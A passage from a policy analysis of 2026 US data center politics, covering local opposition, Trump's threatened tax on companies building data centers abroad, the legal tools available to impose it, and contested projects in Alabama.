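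So far, the case for overruling towns looks weak because local refusals haven't stopped much construction. Data Center Watch listed projects worth about 7% of planned investment as blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026, and some of those may still go ahead. The case would be stronger if Texas and other large states stopped building too, although Congress would then have to overrule states as well as towns.

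### What companies now offer

Technology companies are trying to win communities over by promising to take fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets and pay them more, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). Officials at Google and Meta said they were trying to be more open with places where they want to build. Companies are also pledging to reduce their environmental impact and assuring residents that data centers will raise local property values.

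Some of these offers are worth more than others. A town can enforce a payment that a company puts in a contract. An assurance about property values is only a prediction unless the company agrees to compensate homeowners when prices fall. Companies may have less choice about secrecy, because at least one state passed a law in 2026 that bars counties from signing agreements to hide information about large data centers from the public.

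The Saline Township settlement is unusually strong because it is also a court order. Related Digital's payments came to $14 million, about $6,100 per resident but only 0.03% of the project's $43 billion cost. The board later granted a tax break worth around $16 million, so giving up tax breaks could help a town as much as doubling the payments.

Companies could afford to offer far more. One percent of the Saline project's cost would be $430 million, or almost $190,000 per resident. If a data center is worth more to the company than the harm it does to the neighbors, some payment should leave both better off. But residents may not trust the company to pay, or may care about things that money can't replace. A payment to the township also may not help the people who live closest to the site.

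There's little evidence yet that better offers change votes. The Saline board settled after Related Digital sued, so the deal doesn't show that the payments persuaded anyone. Project Jarvis in Florida lost its planning board vote despite promises about water and distance from the road. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the terms that would have guided their village's talks with a developer. Local authorities in Jay, Maine, approved a data center, but the town badly needed the revenue.

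A much larger offer might still work. Most of the November measures were about data centers in general or a zoning change, with no specific payment attached. The large majority for the bond requirement in Perry, Ohio, suggests that voters care whether they can enforce a promise.

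## Trump's threat of 20 November 2026 and the responses to it

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Senate passed its bill to speed up construction at home, Trump threatened companies that build abroad. He made the threat at a White House press conference, after a trip to Asia that included a summit with the Chinese and Russian presidents, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The conference lasted nearly an hour and a half and covered topics from health care to air traffic control, according to *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference* (Rosenberg, 2026).

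Trump called the tax "a breaking story" and said he hadn't told his own officials about it but was "telling them now," according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026).

### What Trump said

Trump's statements about building abroad don't fit together.

| What Trump said | What it means if taken literally | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "We're not going to allow" companies to build in other countries | A ban | Mollman |
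| "If they do that, they can" | No ban | Rosenberg |
| Companies that do will pay "a tremendous tax" | Building abroad is legal but costs more | Rosenberg |
| Companies that "try and do it" will face "tremendous penalties" | A punishment, perhaps even for unfinished projects | Daly and Cooper |
| The government won't let a project in Finland proceed | A ban on one project | Mollman |

Trump may have meant a tax so high that few companies would choose to pay it, which would reconcile most of these remarks. If the tax were 10% of construction spending, Google would owe about $1.5 billion on its $15.1 billion plan for Finland, and it might pay. At 100%, the tax would double the cost of the plan, and Google would probably build somewhere else. But this doesn't explain Trump's remark that the Finland project wouldn't happen at all.

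It seems more likely that Trump was improvising. He had complained about Google's plan in September, but his officials first heard about the tax at a press conference, so its details probably hadn't been worked out.

Trump didn't name the company that wants to build in Finland, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). He almost certainly meant Google, given his earlier complaint.

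### What he left open

The reported remarks leave out most of what a company would need to know to work out its tax bill:

- **Which companies.** The biggest cloud companies aren't the only ones building abroad. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent data center space to other businesses. The government could tax the landlord, the tenant or both.
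- **Which data centers.** The reference to China suggests that Trump was mainly thinking of AI. But Amazon Web Services has foreign data centers that hold many AI chips and also do ordinary computing, and some are older than large language models, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*.
- **New or existing sites.** Google's data center in Hamina, Finland, opened in 2011. Taxing it would raise money but couldn't change where Google built it.
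- **Owned or leased space.** The Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus in which OpenAI and Oracle are partners. If the tax applied only to the builder, American companies could avoid it by renting from foreign owners.
- **Allied countries.** Trump's only example was in a NATO country, so he doesn't seem to have planned an exemption for allies. He also said the United States would join an AI project with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", Stan reported.
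- **Rate and start date.** He gave neither.
- **Legal basis.** Congress holds the power to tax, as Bragg pointed out, and Trump didn't say whether he would ask it to act.

Whether the tax would cover leased space could matter most. If companies could avoid it by renting, the same chips would still be abroad, but in buildings that American companies no longer controlled.

### Whether China would take the data centers

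Trump's main reason for the threat was that "China will take all of them". He didn't explain what he meant by "take". He could have meant that Chinese companies would rent the computers, that China would steal or seize them, or that it would dominate the market for data centers in other countries.

The evidence is strongest for renting. The United States bars direct sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies still use them by renting capacity in countries that can import them legally, The Express Tribune reported. Deutscher cites press reports that Chinese technology companies have trained models this way in Malaysia.

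However, a tax on American builders is a poor way to stop this. A Chinese company can use a rented server over the internet, so the server's location matters less than whether the operator checks its customers. American companies can check who rents their servers in Finland just as well as in Ohio. If the tax drove them out of Malaysia, foreign operators could take their place and might check less carefully.

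On 16 November, four days before the press conference, the Commerce Department issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, Daly and Cooper reported. The Express Tribune described the move as a restriction on exports of AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries. Under either description, the rules address the renting problem much more directly than a tax on a data center in Finland would.

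Theft and seizure are real risks in some countries, but Trump's "all of them" is an exaggeration. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, listed cybersecurity, clean energy and a growing AI industry among the country's attractions for Google (Curto, 2026, *Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why*). Stubb has an obvious interest in promoting Finland, but a Chinese takeover of a site that Google runs inside a NATO country still seems very unlikely.

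If Trump meant market share, he contradicted his own administration, which had justified its AI export program and the Gulf projects by arguing that China gains when American companies stay out of foreign markets.

Trump also claimed that the United States was ten years ahead of China in making chips (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers*). If he is right, China would struggle to fill foreign data centers with comparable chips, and American companies could stay out of a country with less risk that Chinese companies would take their place. But such a lead would also give Chinese companies a strong reason to rent American chips, which is an argument for checking who rents them.

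### Whether building at home keeps the lead and the jobs

Trump also presented the threat as a way to stay ahead in AI, which he calls "super intelligence", or SI. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said. He compared data centers to chipmaking and said letting chipmaking move abroad had been "very destructive to our country", Stan reported.

The comparison has some merit. Advanced chips are scarce, so a chip that Google installs in Finland is one it can't install in Texas. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's facilities in March also showed that foreign sites can be exposed to wars that American ones aren't.

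A data center is much easier to replace than a chip industry. Chipmaking depends on skills that companies build over decades, and a country that loses them may struggle to get them back. A data center is mostly equipment that a company buys, and Google keeps its engineers and chip designs when it builds in Finland. It can also keep building in the United States, where Cleanview listed 604 data centers under construction on 5 December. Depending on one region for a large share of computing would be more dangerous, so the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi supports Trump's argument better than Finland does.

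Trump said that the United States and China lead in AI and that "there really is no third place". If so, an American data center in Finland doesn't help a serious competitor unless China gets access to it.

The argument about jobs mostly concerns construction, because moving Google's Finnish plan to the United States would create many temporary jobs but far fewer permanent ones. The move would also require American sites for data centers with up to about half the capacity of the campus in Saline Township, Michigan.

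### Services that must run near their users

A tax can bring work to the United States only if companies can do that work there. In a comment published with Bragg's article, Ina Fried of Axios objected that even companies with American data centers often need foreign ones for reliability, for short response times, and to comply with laws on where they process data.

The Express Tribune gives payment processing as an example of work that needs quick responses. If approving a card payment took five consecutive exchanges between Texas and Tokyo, and signals took about 50 milliseconds each way, the travel time would add up to half a second. Sending large amounts of data over long distances also costs money, which gives a company with many foreign users another reason to build near them.

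The objection is strong for payments and for data that the law requires companies to keep in a region, but weak for training AI models, which companies can do almost anywhere with enough power. A tax on foreign training sites would therefore bring more work to the United States, with less harm to foreign customers, than a tax on every foreign data center.

Such a tax would be harder to enforce, though. Companies can use many of the same chips to train models and to answer users' requests, so the government would have to check how companies were using them. A company could also open a site to serve local users and switch it to training later.

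### "Make them pay you"

On 31 August, nine weeks before the election, Trump urged communities to accept data centers and "let Data Reign", arguing that the centers would make them "successful and rich", according to ABC7 Chicago's *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). In the election, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

In November he repeated the advice and put more emphasis on bargaining. His advice to communities dealing with developers was to "make them pay you" but not to "shut them off", according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He promised that communities would make a lot of money and pay lower taxes, and that electricity would be cheaper because the companies would build their own power plants.

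Trump said data center builders in Louisiana were paying teachers $50,000 to get a project approved, and that residents in another place were getting $10,000 each. Stan noted that Trump named neither project, which makes the claims hard to check.

Whether a company can afford $10,000 a resident depends on how many people live nearby. In Saline Township, with 2,277 people, the payments would total about $23 million, which is more than the $14 million the developer promised there but only 0.05% of the project's $43 billion price. In Piqua, Ohio, with about 20,000 people, they would total about $200 million, a fifth of the reported $1 billion price of Meta's data center. So Trump's advice works best for small places with very large projects. Those are common, since two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas.

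The promise of cheaper electricity is weaker. A data center that supplies all its own power keeps its neighbors' bills from rising but doesn't lower them unless the company also sells cheap surplus power or helps pay for the existing grid. Taxes may not fall either if the town returns the revenue to the developer as a tax break.

### How the advice fits with the threat

The advice and the threat are both meant to get companies to build in the United States. "We want them to build it here," Trump said. According to Deutscher, he added that the data centers would go to West Virginia if Texas or California wouldn't take them.

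The threat could even help communities bargain. A developer that can easily move a project to Finland has less reason to pay an American town, so a large tax on building abroad would let the town ask for more. The effect may be small, because a developer can usually find another American town more easily than another country, and Trump's remark about West Virginia helps developers make that point. West Virginia has also limited local control over data centers, so communities there have less power to demand the payments he recommends. Telling towns not to "shut them off" also weakens their position, because a developer has less reason to pay a town that won't refuse its project.

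The bigger problem is that the tax wouldn't make American towns more willing to approve projects. ABC News described local opposition that blocks permits as a bottleneck for the industry. If towns keep refusing and the tax discourages companies from building abroad, the United States could end up with fewer data centers both at home and abroad. That isn't likely yet, because opposition has affected only a small share of planned investment.

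### The first responses

The White House didn't retract the threat. Its *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), a summary of the press conference published that evening, repeated the remarks about data centers. The headline promoted a possible deal on health care and didn't mention data centers. According to Stan, none of the White House's releases that Friday set out a policy.

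Daly and Cooper reported that at the press conference Trump praised the permitting bill the Senate had passed the day before and predicted "tremendous amounts of new building". He signed the bill on 3 December. EconoTimes' list of the bill's subjects doesn't include a tax on foreign data centers. The omission is weak evidence that Trump had dropped the idea, because the Senate had finished the bill's text before he announced the tax.

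A later bill would probably need Democratic votes, since Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January. According to Rosenberg, Trump said he could work with them on health care and was already doing so on tax incentives for film and television. Trump also said Democrats had raised immigration reform. Rosenberg didn't list the data center tax among the areas where a deal was possible. Some Democrats might like to tax large technology companies, but many also want fewer data centers built in the United States and may not want to encourage more.

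Amazon Web Services had announced in October that it would invest €18 billion in Germany in 2027, partly in data centers, and Deutscher suggested that a significant tax could lead some companies to revise such plans. The Google and Meta officials who spoke to Daly and Cooper talked about winning over American communities. Neither that article nor the early reports by Axios, Newsweek and Reuters quoted a response to the tax from a technology company, an industry group, the European Union or a Gulf government. Those reports run only to 22 November, so objections or an order may have come later.

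The chip rules of 16 November drew a quicker reaction. At least two chipmakers suspended some hardware shipments within days, according to a Financial Times report that Deutscher cites. A company has to act at once on a written rule because it can be punished for breaking it, but it could wait to see whether the government put the tax in writing.

By the next day, the Finnish newspaper Ilta-Sanomat had asked a professor why Trump had singled out Finland and what his outburst would mean for Google's project there, according to Cedar News' *Professori arvioi* (2026). Finnish leaders had been calm about Trump's earlier complaint. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said in September that he wasn't "very worried" and didn't expect Google to withdraw because of Trump, according to Suopanki (2026), in *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*. But Trump hadn't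 yet threatened a tax, so Orpo's remarks don't show how Finland would judge the risk now.

Google had already suspended work at Muhos and Kajaani in October because of a Finnish environmental ruling, and that halt could last until spring, so it will be hard to tell from the building sites whether the threat worked. Google's decision on whether to restart once the Finnish authorities allow it would be a better sign.

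## Whether the government could penalize building abroad

Trump can't tax foreign data centers on his own, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. In February 2026 the Supreme Court stopped him from using emergency powers to impose tariffs. He has much more control over the chips inside a data center, and a chip restriction could stop a foreign project without a tax.

### A tax passed by Congress

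In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the administration conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. A tax on foreign data centers would need a bill that starts in the House, passes both chambers and gets the president's signature.

Such a bill could easily apply to a site abroad. Congress can tax an American parent company on the profits of its foreign subsidiaries, so Google couldn't avoid the tax by building through its subsidiary Tuike Finland. But an annual charge for owning a data center in Finland could be struck down, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and property taxes are direct. A higher tax on the subsidiary's profits would be safer, and a one-time charge on construction would probably be upheld too.

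American companies already owe some US tax on foreign profits. The corporate rate is 21%, but since the start of 2026 a deduction has cut it to 12.6% for most profits that foreign subsidiaries earn. The parent can subtract 90% of the income tax that the subsidiary paid abroad from its US bill. If a Finnish data center made a profit of $100 million and paid Finland 20%, the parent's credit of up to $18 million would cover its US bill of $12.6 million, so it would owe the US nothing. If the data center were in a country with no corporate tax, the parent would owe the full $12.6 million.

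In 2025, Congress removed one tax benefit for building abroad. Companies had been able to exempt from this tax a 10% return on their foreign buildings and equipment, which make up almost all of a data center. Companies can also deduct the full cost of new servers at once if the servers are in the United States, but must spread the deduction over several years if they are abroad. The tax code therefore already favors building at home, but only modestly.

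Republicans control the outgoing Congress until 3 January 2027, about six weeks after Trump's announcement. An ordinary tax bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. A bill passed through a budget procedure called reconciliation needs only a majority, but both chambers have to adopt a budget resolution first, which leaves very little time.

Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote. Many have wanted to tax foreign profits more heavily, and President Biden proposed a 21% rate in 2021. Trump could sign a general increase and present it as his data center tax, but it would also apply to drug companies and other multinationals. It would have little effect on data centers in Finland, since at 21%, with today's credit for foreign taxes, the one in the example would owe an extra $3 million on its $100 million profit.

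### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president act within hours. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country. He can then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transactions in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. Google's Finnish plan would probably meet the foreign-interest requirement because it involves land the company bought from a Finnish state enterprise.

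Trump was the first president to use the law for tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law doesn't authorize tariffs. The majority reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports doesn't ordinarily include the power to tax them, and that none of the other powers the law lists is a way to raise revenue.

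That reasoning seems to rule out a tax on foreign data centers under IEEPA. Calling the tax a fee wouldn't help much, because the majority objected to raising revenue without clear permission from Congress. The argument for a data center tax is also weaker than the one the Court rejected, because the government could at least argue that tariffs regulate imports, and a data center in Finland isn't an import.

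The Court's ruling against tariffs may still leave the president able to forbid a foreign project that he can't tax. The administration had argued that if IEEPA lets a president prohibit imports, it must also let him take the milder step of taxing them. The Court answered that tariffs are different "in kind, not degree" from the law's other powers. IEEPA also allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction for companies that break a valid order. For Google's $15.1 billion plan, the fine could be as much as $30 billion.

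Since January 2025, Treasury rules based on IEEPA have restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. These rules are a precedent for controlling what American companies do with their money abroad. Applying the same power to Finland would be much harder to justify, because the government would have to explain why an American company's data center in a NATO country is an extraordinary threat.

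Courts usually defer to presidents on whether an emergency exists, so a ban might still survive. The justices who ruled against the tariffs did so for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of great economic or political importance. They might object to a ban that disrupted a large industry. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the ordinary meaning of IEEPA's words was enough to rule out tariffs, but those words include "prohibit," which could support a ban. The three dissenters read IEEPA broadly enough to include tariffs.

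Even an illegal order could do a lot of damage before a court ended it. Trump announced his first IEEPA tariffs on 1 February 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but put their decisions on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled more than a year later. A ban that lasted as long would cover half of the two years in which Google plans to invest in Finland.

### Tariffs on chips and servers

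Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Tariffs under Section 232 have a much firmer legal basis than tariffs under IEEPA. The Supreme Court noted in February that Section 232 explicitly mentions duties and gives the president wide discretion, and it left in place a 1976 ruling that allowed import fees under the law.

The Commerce Department has to investigate first. Its chip investigation began on 1 April 2025 and took almost nine months. On 14 January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and products containing them, effective the next day (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). Now that the investigation is finished, Trump could change the duty by issuing another proclamation.

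The duty has little effect on American data centers because it exempts chips that companies import for use in them. It also exempts chips for research, startups, repairs, public agencies and several other uses in the United States. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country largely free of the duty in the first half of 2026. At 25%, the duty on all of them would have been about $36 billion.

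In August 2026, the administration was considering extending chip tariffs to laptops, game consoles and servers, and possibly dropping the data center exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. The Commerce Department was due to give Trump a review of the data center chip market by 1 July. It hadn't published one by 27 August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy on 2 September and said companies that produce in the United States wouldn't pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The exemption was still under review in late October.

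An import duty is a poor tool for punishing construction abroad, because the government collects it only when goods enter the United States. A server shipped from an Asian factory to a data center in Finland never incurs it. Ending the exemption would raise the cost of building data centers in the United States but not in Finland.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25% duty on chips and servers would work like a 15.6% tax on building a data center in the United States and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. The group wants to keep and widen the exemption, so its estimate may be too high. Even so, a company that had to pay the duty in Ohio but not in Finland would have a new reason to build in Finland.

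The same problem applies to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to other countries' trade practices. In October, the administration was close to deciding on tariffs against foreign "excess capacity." CCIA asked it to exempt data center equipment from those too, pointing out that the industry has a shortage of this equipment.

Trump could still use the exemption as leverage. If he offered it only to companies that kept their AI data centers in the United States, a company that imports $20 billion of servers a year would have to pay $5 billion a year if it built one abroad. Google plans to spend about $7.5 billion a year in Finland, so a charge of that size could easily change its plans.

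Section 232 probably does not let the government penalize companies for building abroad. The law lets the president adjust imports, and a company could argue that a data center in Finland has nothing to do with how many chips enter the United States. The administration could reply that the January proclamation already treats imports differently depending on whether they help build up the American technology industry. It also raises the possibility of lower tariffs for companies that invest in American chip production. But rewarding investment in the industry under investigation is easier to defend than punishing a separate investment abroad.

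### Export controls

Export controls avoid most of these problems because they apply to equipment sent abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to export advanced AI chips. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a company can't avoid them by shipping directly from Taiwan.

An AI data center can't run without chips, so a government that can refuse a license for them doesn't need to control the land, the building or the power supply. The Gulf companies G42 and Humain, for example, needed the department's approval to buy Nvidia's chips.

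The department has also considered using this power to increase investment at home. A draft rule of March 2026 tied the largest foreign chip orders to investment in American data centers, similar to the promise the Emirates made in 2025. The rule would probably have been a light burden for American cloud companies, which already spend heavily at home, and a heavier one for foreign buyers with no American projects.

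The draft doesn't seem to have become a rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rules, describes a long period without a clear system for AI chip exports and lists no such investment condition among the changes. The November rules also formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule.

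### The remote access rules of November 2026

The Commerce Department filed the new rules on 16 November, and they took effect on 19 November, the day before Trump's threat. The department's export control bureau said the rules are meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries (BIS, 2026). It said they had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rainey noted that the threat came soon after revelations that Nvidia processors had reached China despite the ban on selling them there.

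One part of the rules applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. That is about 700 to 860 chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, so a Chinese customer could reach it by using a tiny share of a large campus.

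The rules make the threshold hard to avoid. They add together the computing at sites that a company links and runs as one system. They also apply when a data center changes how it uses chips it already has, or when a supplier builds the chips into a foreign-made server. Data centers that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports.

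The other part requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. But it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports the transactions. So an American cloud company can still build in Malaysia without a new license, while a Malaysian competitor may need one.

The Trump administration's rules gave American companies an advantage over foreign ones in five countries. A day after the rules took effect, Trump threatened to tax American companies for building abroad, which would do nearly the opposite.

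Finland isn't on the list of five or in the country groups for which the rules restored older license requirements. Google can probably bring chips there without a license unless it plans to sell a lot of computing to Chinese companies. To stop the project, the department would have to write a new rule for Finland or for the whole world.

The government could act quickly. The November rules took effect three days after the department filed them, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations in court. A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department had exceeded its powers.

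The 2018 law directs the government to use export controls only as far as necessary to protect national security or advance foreign policy, after considering their effect on the economy. Creating domestic construction jobs fits neither purpose well. Concerns about theft or Chinese access fit better, but they are stronger for some countries than others. Under a worldwide restriction, Nvidia and other chipmakers would also lose sales to foreign customers who had no plans to build in the United States.

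Export controls are much weaker once the chips are abroad. The government can punish a company for moving them or using them in a forbidden way, but it can't easily get them back. It could refuse licenses for replacements, which would matter more each year as the old chips became outdated.

### Charging for a license

Trump could try to turn export controls into a tax by selling licenses. A company that wanted to send chips to a foreign data center would pay a percentage of their value, which he could set as high as he liked.

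The first of two legal obstacles is that the 2018 law bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. The administration might call the payment a share of the sale instead of an application fee, but it would still be a payment for the license.

The Constitution's Export Clause also bars taxes on goods exported from any state. The government can charge exporters for a service it provides, but the charge must match the cost of that service. In 1998, the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo. A 25% charge on chips would have the same flaw. However, the clause may not protect chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Finland, because they are not exported from any American state.

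The January tariff may be a way around both obstacles. Trump had said that the United States would get 25% of the sales when it let companies sell certain advanced chips to China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, another law firm's analysis, explains how an import duty could collect the same amount:

1. A foreign factory makes the chips, and the supplier wants to sell them to China.
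2. The export rules require an independent test in the United States, so the supplier has to import them.
3. The chips owe the 25% duty because they won't stay in the United States for one of the exempt uses.
4. The supplier gets its license and ships them to China.

Importers can often get a duty refunded when they re-export the goods, but Trump's proclamation ruled that out for these chips. The duty covers only chips in two performance ranges, which White & Case thinks are meant to capture Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

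Without Congress, Trump could probably come closest to his tax by trying the same method on chips for Finland. The government would have to require a license for those chips and testing in the United States, and widen the duty to cover whichever chips Google uses. If a 25% duty on chips and servers added 15.6% to the cost of a data center, as CCIA estimates for American sites, Google would pay about $2.4 billion more for its Finnish plan.

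A duty on goods that enter the country only for a test would also invite a lawsuit, because a company could argue that it is a tax on exports. The testing requirement is easier to defend for chips going to China, since Washington limits which ones can be sold there, than for chips going to an ally that can already buy better ones.

### Pressure without a new rule

Trump could also use federal contracts to pressure companies that build abroad, without imposing a formal penalty. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and agencies buy computing from them in many other ways. A president can set conditions for federal contractors, but courts expect those conditions to have some connection to economical and efficient purchasing. Several courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors because they thought it exceeded his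 authority.

Cutting off a major cloud company would also hurt the agencies that depend on it, and the Pentagon may want American data centers near its forces overseas. A threat to withhold new contracts is more believable than a threat to cancel existing ones.

The government could use merger reviews mainly to delay companies that build abroad. To block a merger, it has to persuade a court that the deal would harm competition, and a data center in Finland is irrelevant to that. But an agency can keep asking for documents for months, and a company in a hurry may offer concessions to end the review. The tactic doesn't work against a company that isn't trying to buy another one.

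Public criticism is the fastest option and sometimes works. In August 2025, Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, and about two weeks later the company agreed to give the government a stake of roughly 10%. Intel had a lot to lose, though, because it was waiting for federal grants. Google seems to have been less worried by Trump's complaint on 14 September. A month later, it was still planning to resume work in northern Finland after the environmental assessments.

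Informal pressure on a company works better when the company also depends on a formal government decision. The biggest cloud companies all benefit from the chip tariff exemption, which the president can end by proclamation, so he may be able to pressure them without mentioning it.

### How the routes compare

The table ranks the routes by how well each would probably hold up in court as a penalty for building abroad.

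| Route | Legal strength | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax passed by Congress | Very strong if it taxes profits | Months or longer | Democrats control the next Congress |
| Export controls | Strong when the reason is security | Days | Needs a new rule to reach Finland |
| Section 232 tariff | Strong for imports, doubtful as a penalty for foreign sites | Days | Makes American data centers more expensive |
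| Ban under IEEPA | Uncertain | Same day | Needs a foreign threat |
| Contract and merger pressure | Weak if a company sues | Days to months | Works only on companies that need something |
| Fee for an export license | Weak | With the next license | The 2018 law and the Export Clause |
| Tax under IEEPA | Almost none | Same day | The February 2026 ruling |

Lawyers already disagree about how far the export rules can go. In the November rules, the Commerce Department took positions on whether earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies were legal, and Morrison Foerster called those positions "significant but contestable". The firm also advised companies to consider objecting to how the department adds linked data centers together. These disputes are about Chinese customers, where the department's security argument is strongest. The department would find it harder to defend a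 rule against an American company that served Europeans from a data center in Finland.

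## The Alabama report and a company's choice between home and abroad

Hours after Trump threatened to tax companies that build data centers abroad, Duggins (2026) reported for Alabama Public Radio that a company considering a data center in Alabama could face penalties if it builds overseas instead. Whether a tax would bring such a company to Alabama depends on how much the company would save by building abroad.

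### The unnamed company

Pat Duggins and the Associated Press share the byline. The opening sentence, about "a tremendous tax" on American companies, closely matches the AP's national story. The next sentence applies the threat to one company considering Alabama. Daly and Cooper's AP account of the press conference mentions no such company, so the station probably added the Alabama connection itself. The story also calls the threat a "mandate", which is too strong because Trump had issued no order.

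The headline and summary don't name the company or the site, and other coverage of Alabama's data centers doesn't settle the question. The station tagged the story with Tuscaloosa County, Mobile County and Huntsville, but those places fit several companies:

- **Tuscaloosa County.** The developer Applied Digital plans a $3.2 billion data center in the town of Brookwood, according to Marketplace's *Data center opposition is forging unlikely bipartisan alliances in Alabama* (2026). Marketplace links the project to a 210 MW lease with a large American cloud company. PTC's *Applied Digital Signs 210 MW Lease at Delta Forge 2* (2026) doesn't name the tenant and says only that the site is in a southern state.
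- **Mobile County.** Beacon, a Canadian developer, plans a $6 billion campus at Calvert, according to w.media's *Beacon commits US$ 6 billion to Alabama data center hub* (2026). Edged Energy, a New York company, has proposed a $93 million data center in Prichard, according to Bay Business News' *Data Center Proposed For Prichard, Some Locals Push Back*.
- **Huntsville.** Facebook opened the first two of six buildings there in September 2021, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Social media giant Facebook opens data center in Huntsville* (2021).

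Beacon is a poor match, because Trump threatened American companies. The tags may also just be places the station often covers, so they aren't enough to identify the company.

It's also unclear whether the company is choosing between Alabama and a foreign site or wants to build in both. The tax would push it toward Alabama if it has to choose, but if it wants both, it would owe the tax on the foreign site whatever it did in Alabama.

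Google already builds in both Alabama and Finland. In June it announced in *We're strengthening our presence in Alabama through new investments and community support* (2026) that it would spend $1.5 billion over 2026 and 2027 to expand its Jackson County campus. That is $750 million a year, about a tenth of what it plans to spend each year in Finland. Nothing identifies Google as the company in the story, and Jackson County isn't among the tags. But Google's plans show that a company can invest in Alabama and still be a target of Trump's threat.

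### What companies are building in Alabama

Google's Jackson County data center has operated since 2019 on the site of a former coal plant. Google says it pays all its own power and infrastructure costs there. It also promised $2 million for local energy efficiency and home weatherization, and $550,000 for school science kits. These pledges total about 0.2% of the expansion, the same share as its promise to the four Finnish municipalities. Google gave ABC News a rare look inside the campus that week, as public backlash grew, according to Schulze, Kohlberg and Nichols (2026), in *On the site of a former Alabama coal plant, Google bets big*.

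The proposal in Bessemer is much larger. Hedgepeth and Isom (2025), in *Fact-Checking Claims About a Proposed Hyperscale Data Center*, put its cost at $14.5 billion. For 1,200 MW, that is about $12 million per megawatt, close to CSIS's estimate for a building without its chips, so the full investment could be far higher. WBHM's *This small Alabama town was part of the Manhattan Project* reports that the plan covers 4.5 million square feet and that the mayor, the city attorney and at least one county development official signed nondisclosure agreements. Residents fought the project, and the developer suggested that misinformation caused their concerns. The city council rezoned the land despite their opposition.

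Foreign companies are also coming to Alabama. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, applied in January 2026 for a permit to turn a former bank operations center in Birmingham into an AI campus, according to Yellowhammer News' *Permit filed for multibillion-dollar, 75-acre data center in Birmingham*. Beacon plans more than ten campuses across Canada and the United States, totaling about 6 GW. If Canada or European countries copied Trump's idea and taxed their own companies for building abroad, Alabama could lose projects like these.

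A tax that covered only American builders would also let Beacon build in Alberta and rent the space to an American cloud company.

### The fights in Brookwood and Lowndes County

Brookwood has about 2,500 people. Applied Digital announced a new campus in June 2026 without giving its location, and in September the city council rezoned a residential area. The mayor, Joe Barger, had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Thatcher Rotenberry, a student from Brookwood, told Marketplace that Barger warned residents at the first meeting that he would cut off anyone who mentioned a data center. Barger said the purpose of the rezoning became public on the day the council approved it. He defended the agreement as a way to keep information from rival developers, and said residents should trust the officials they elected.

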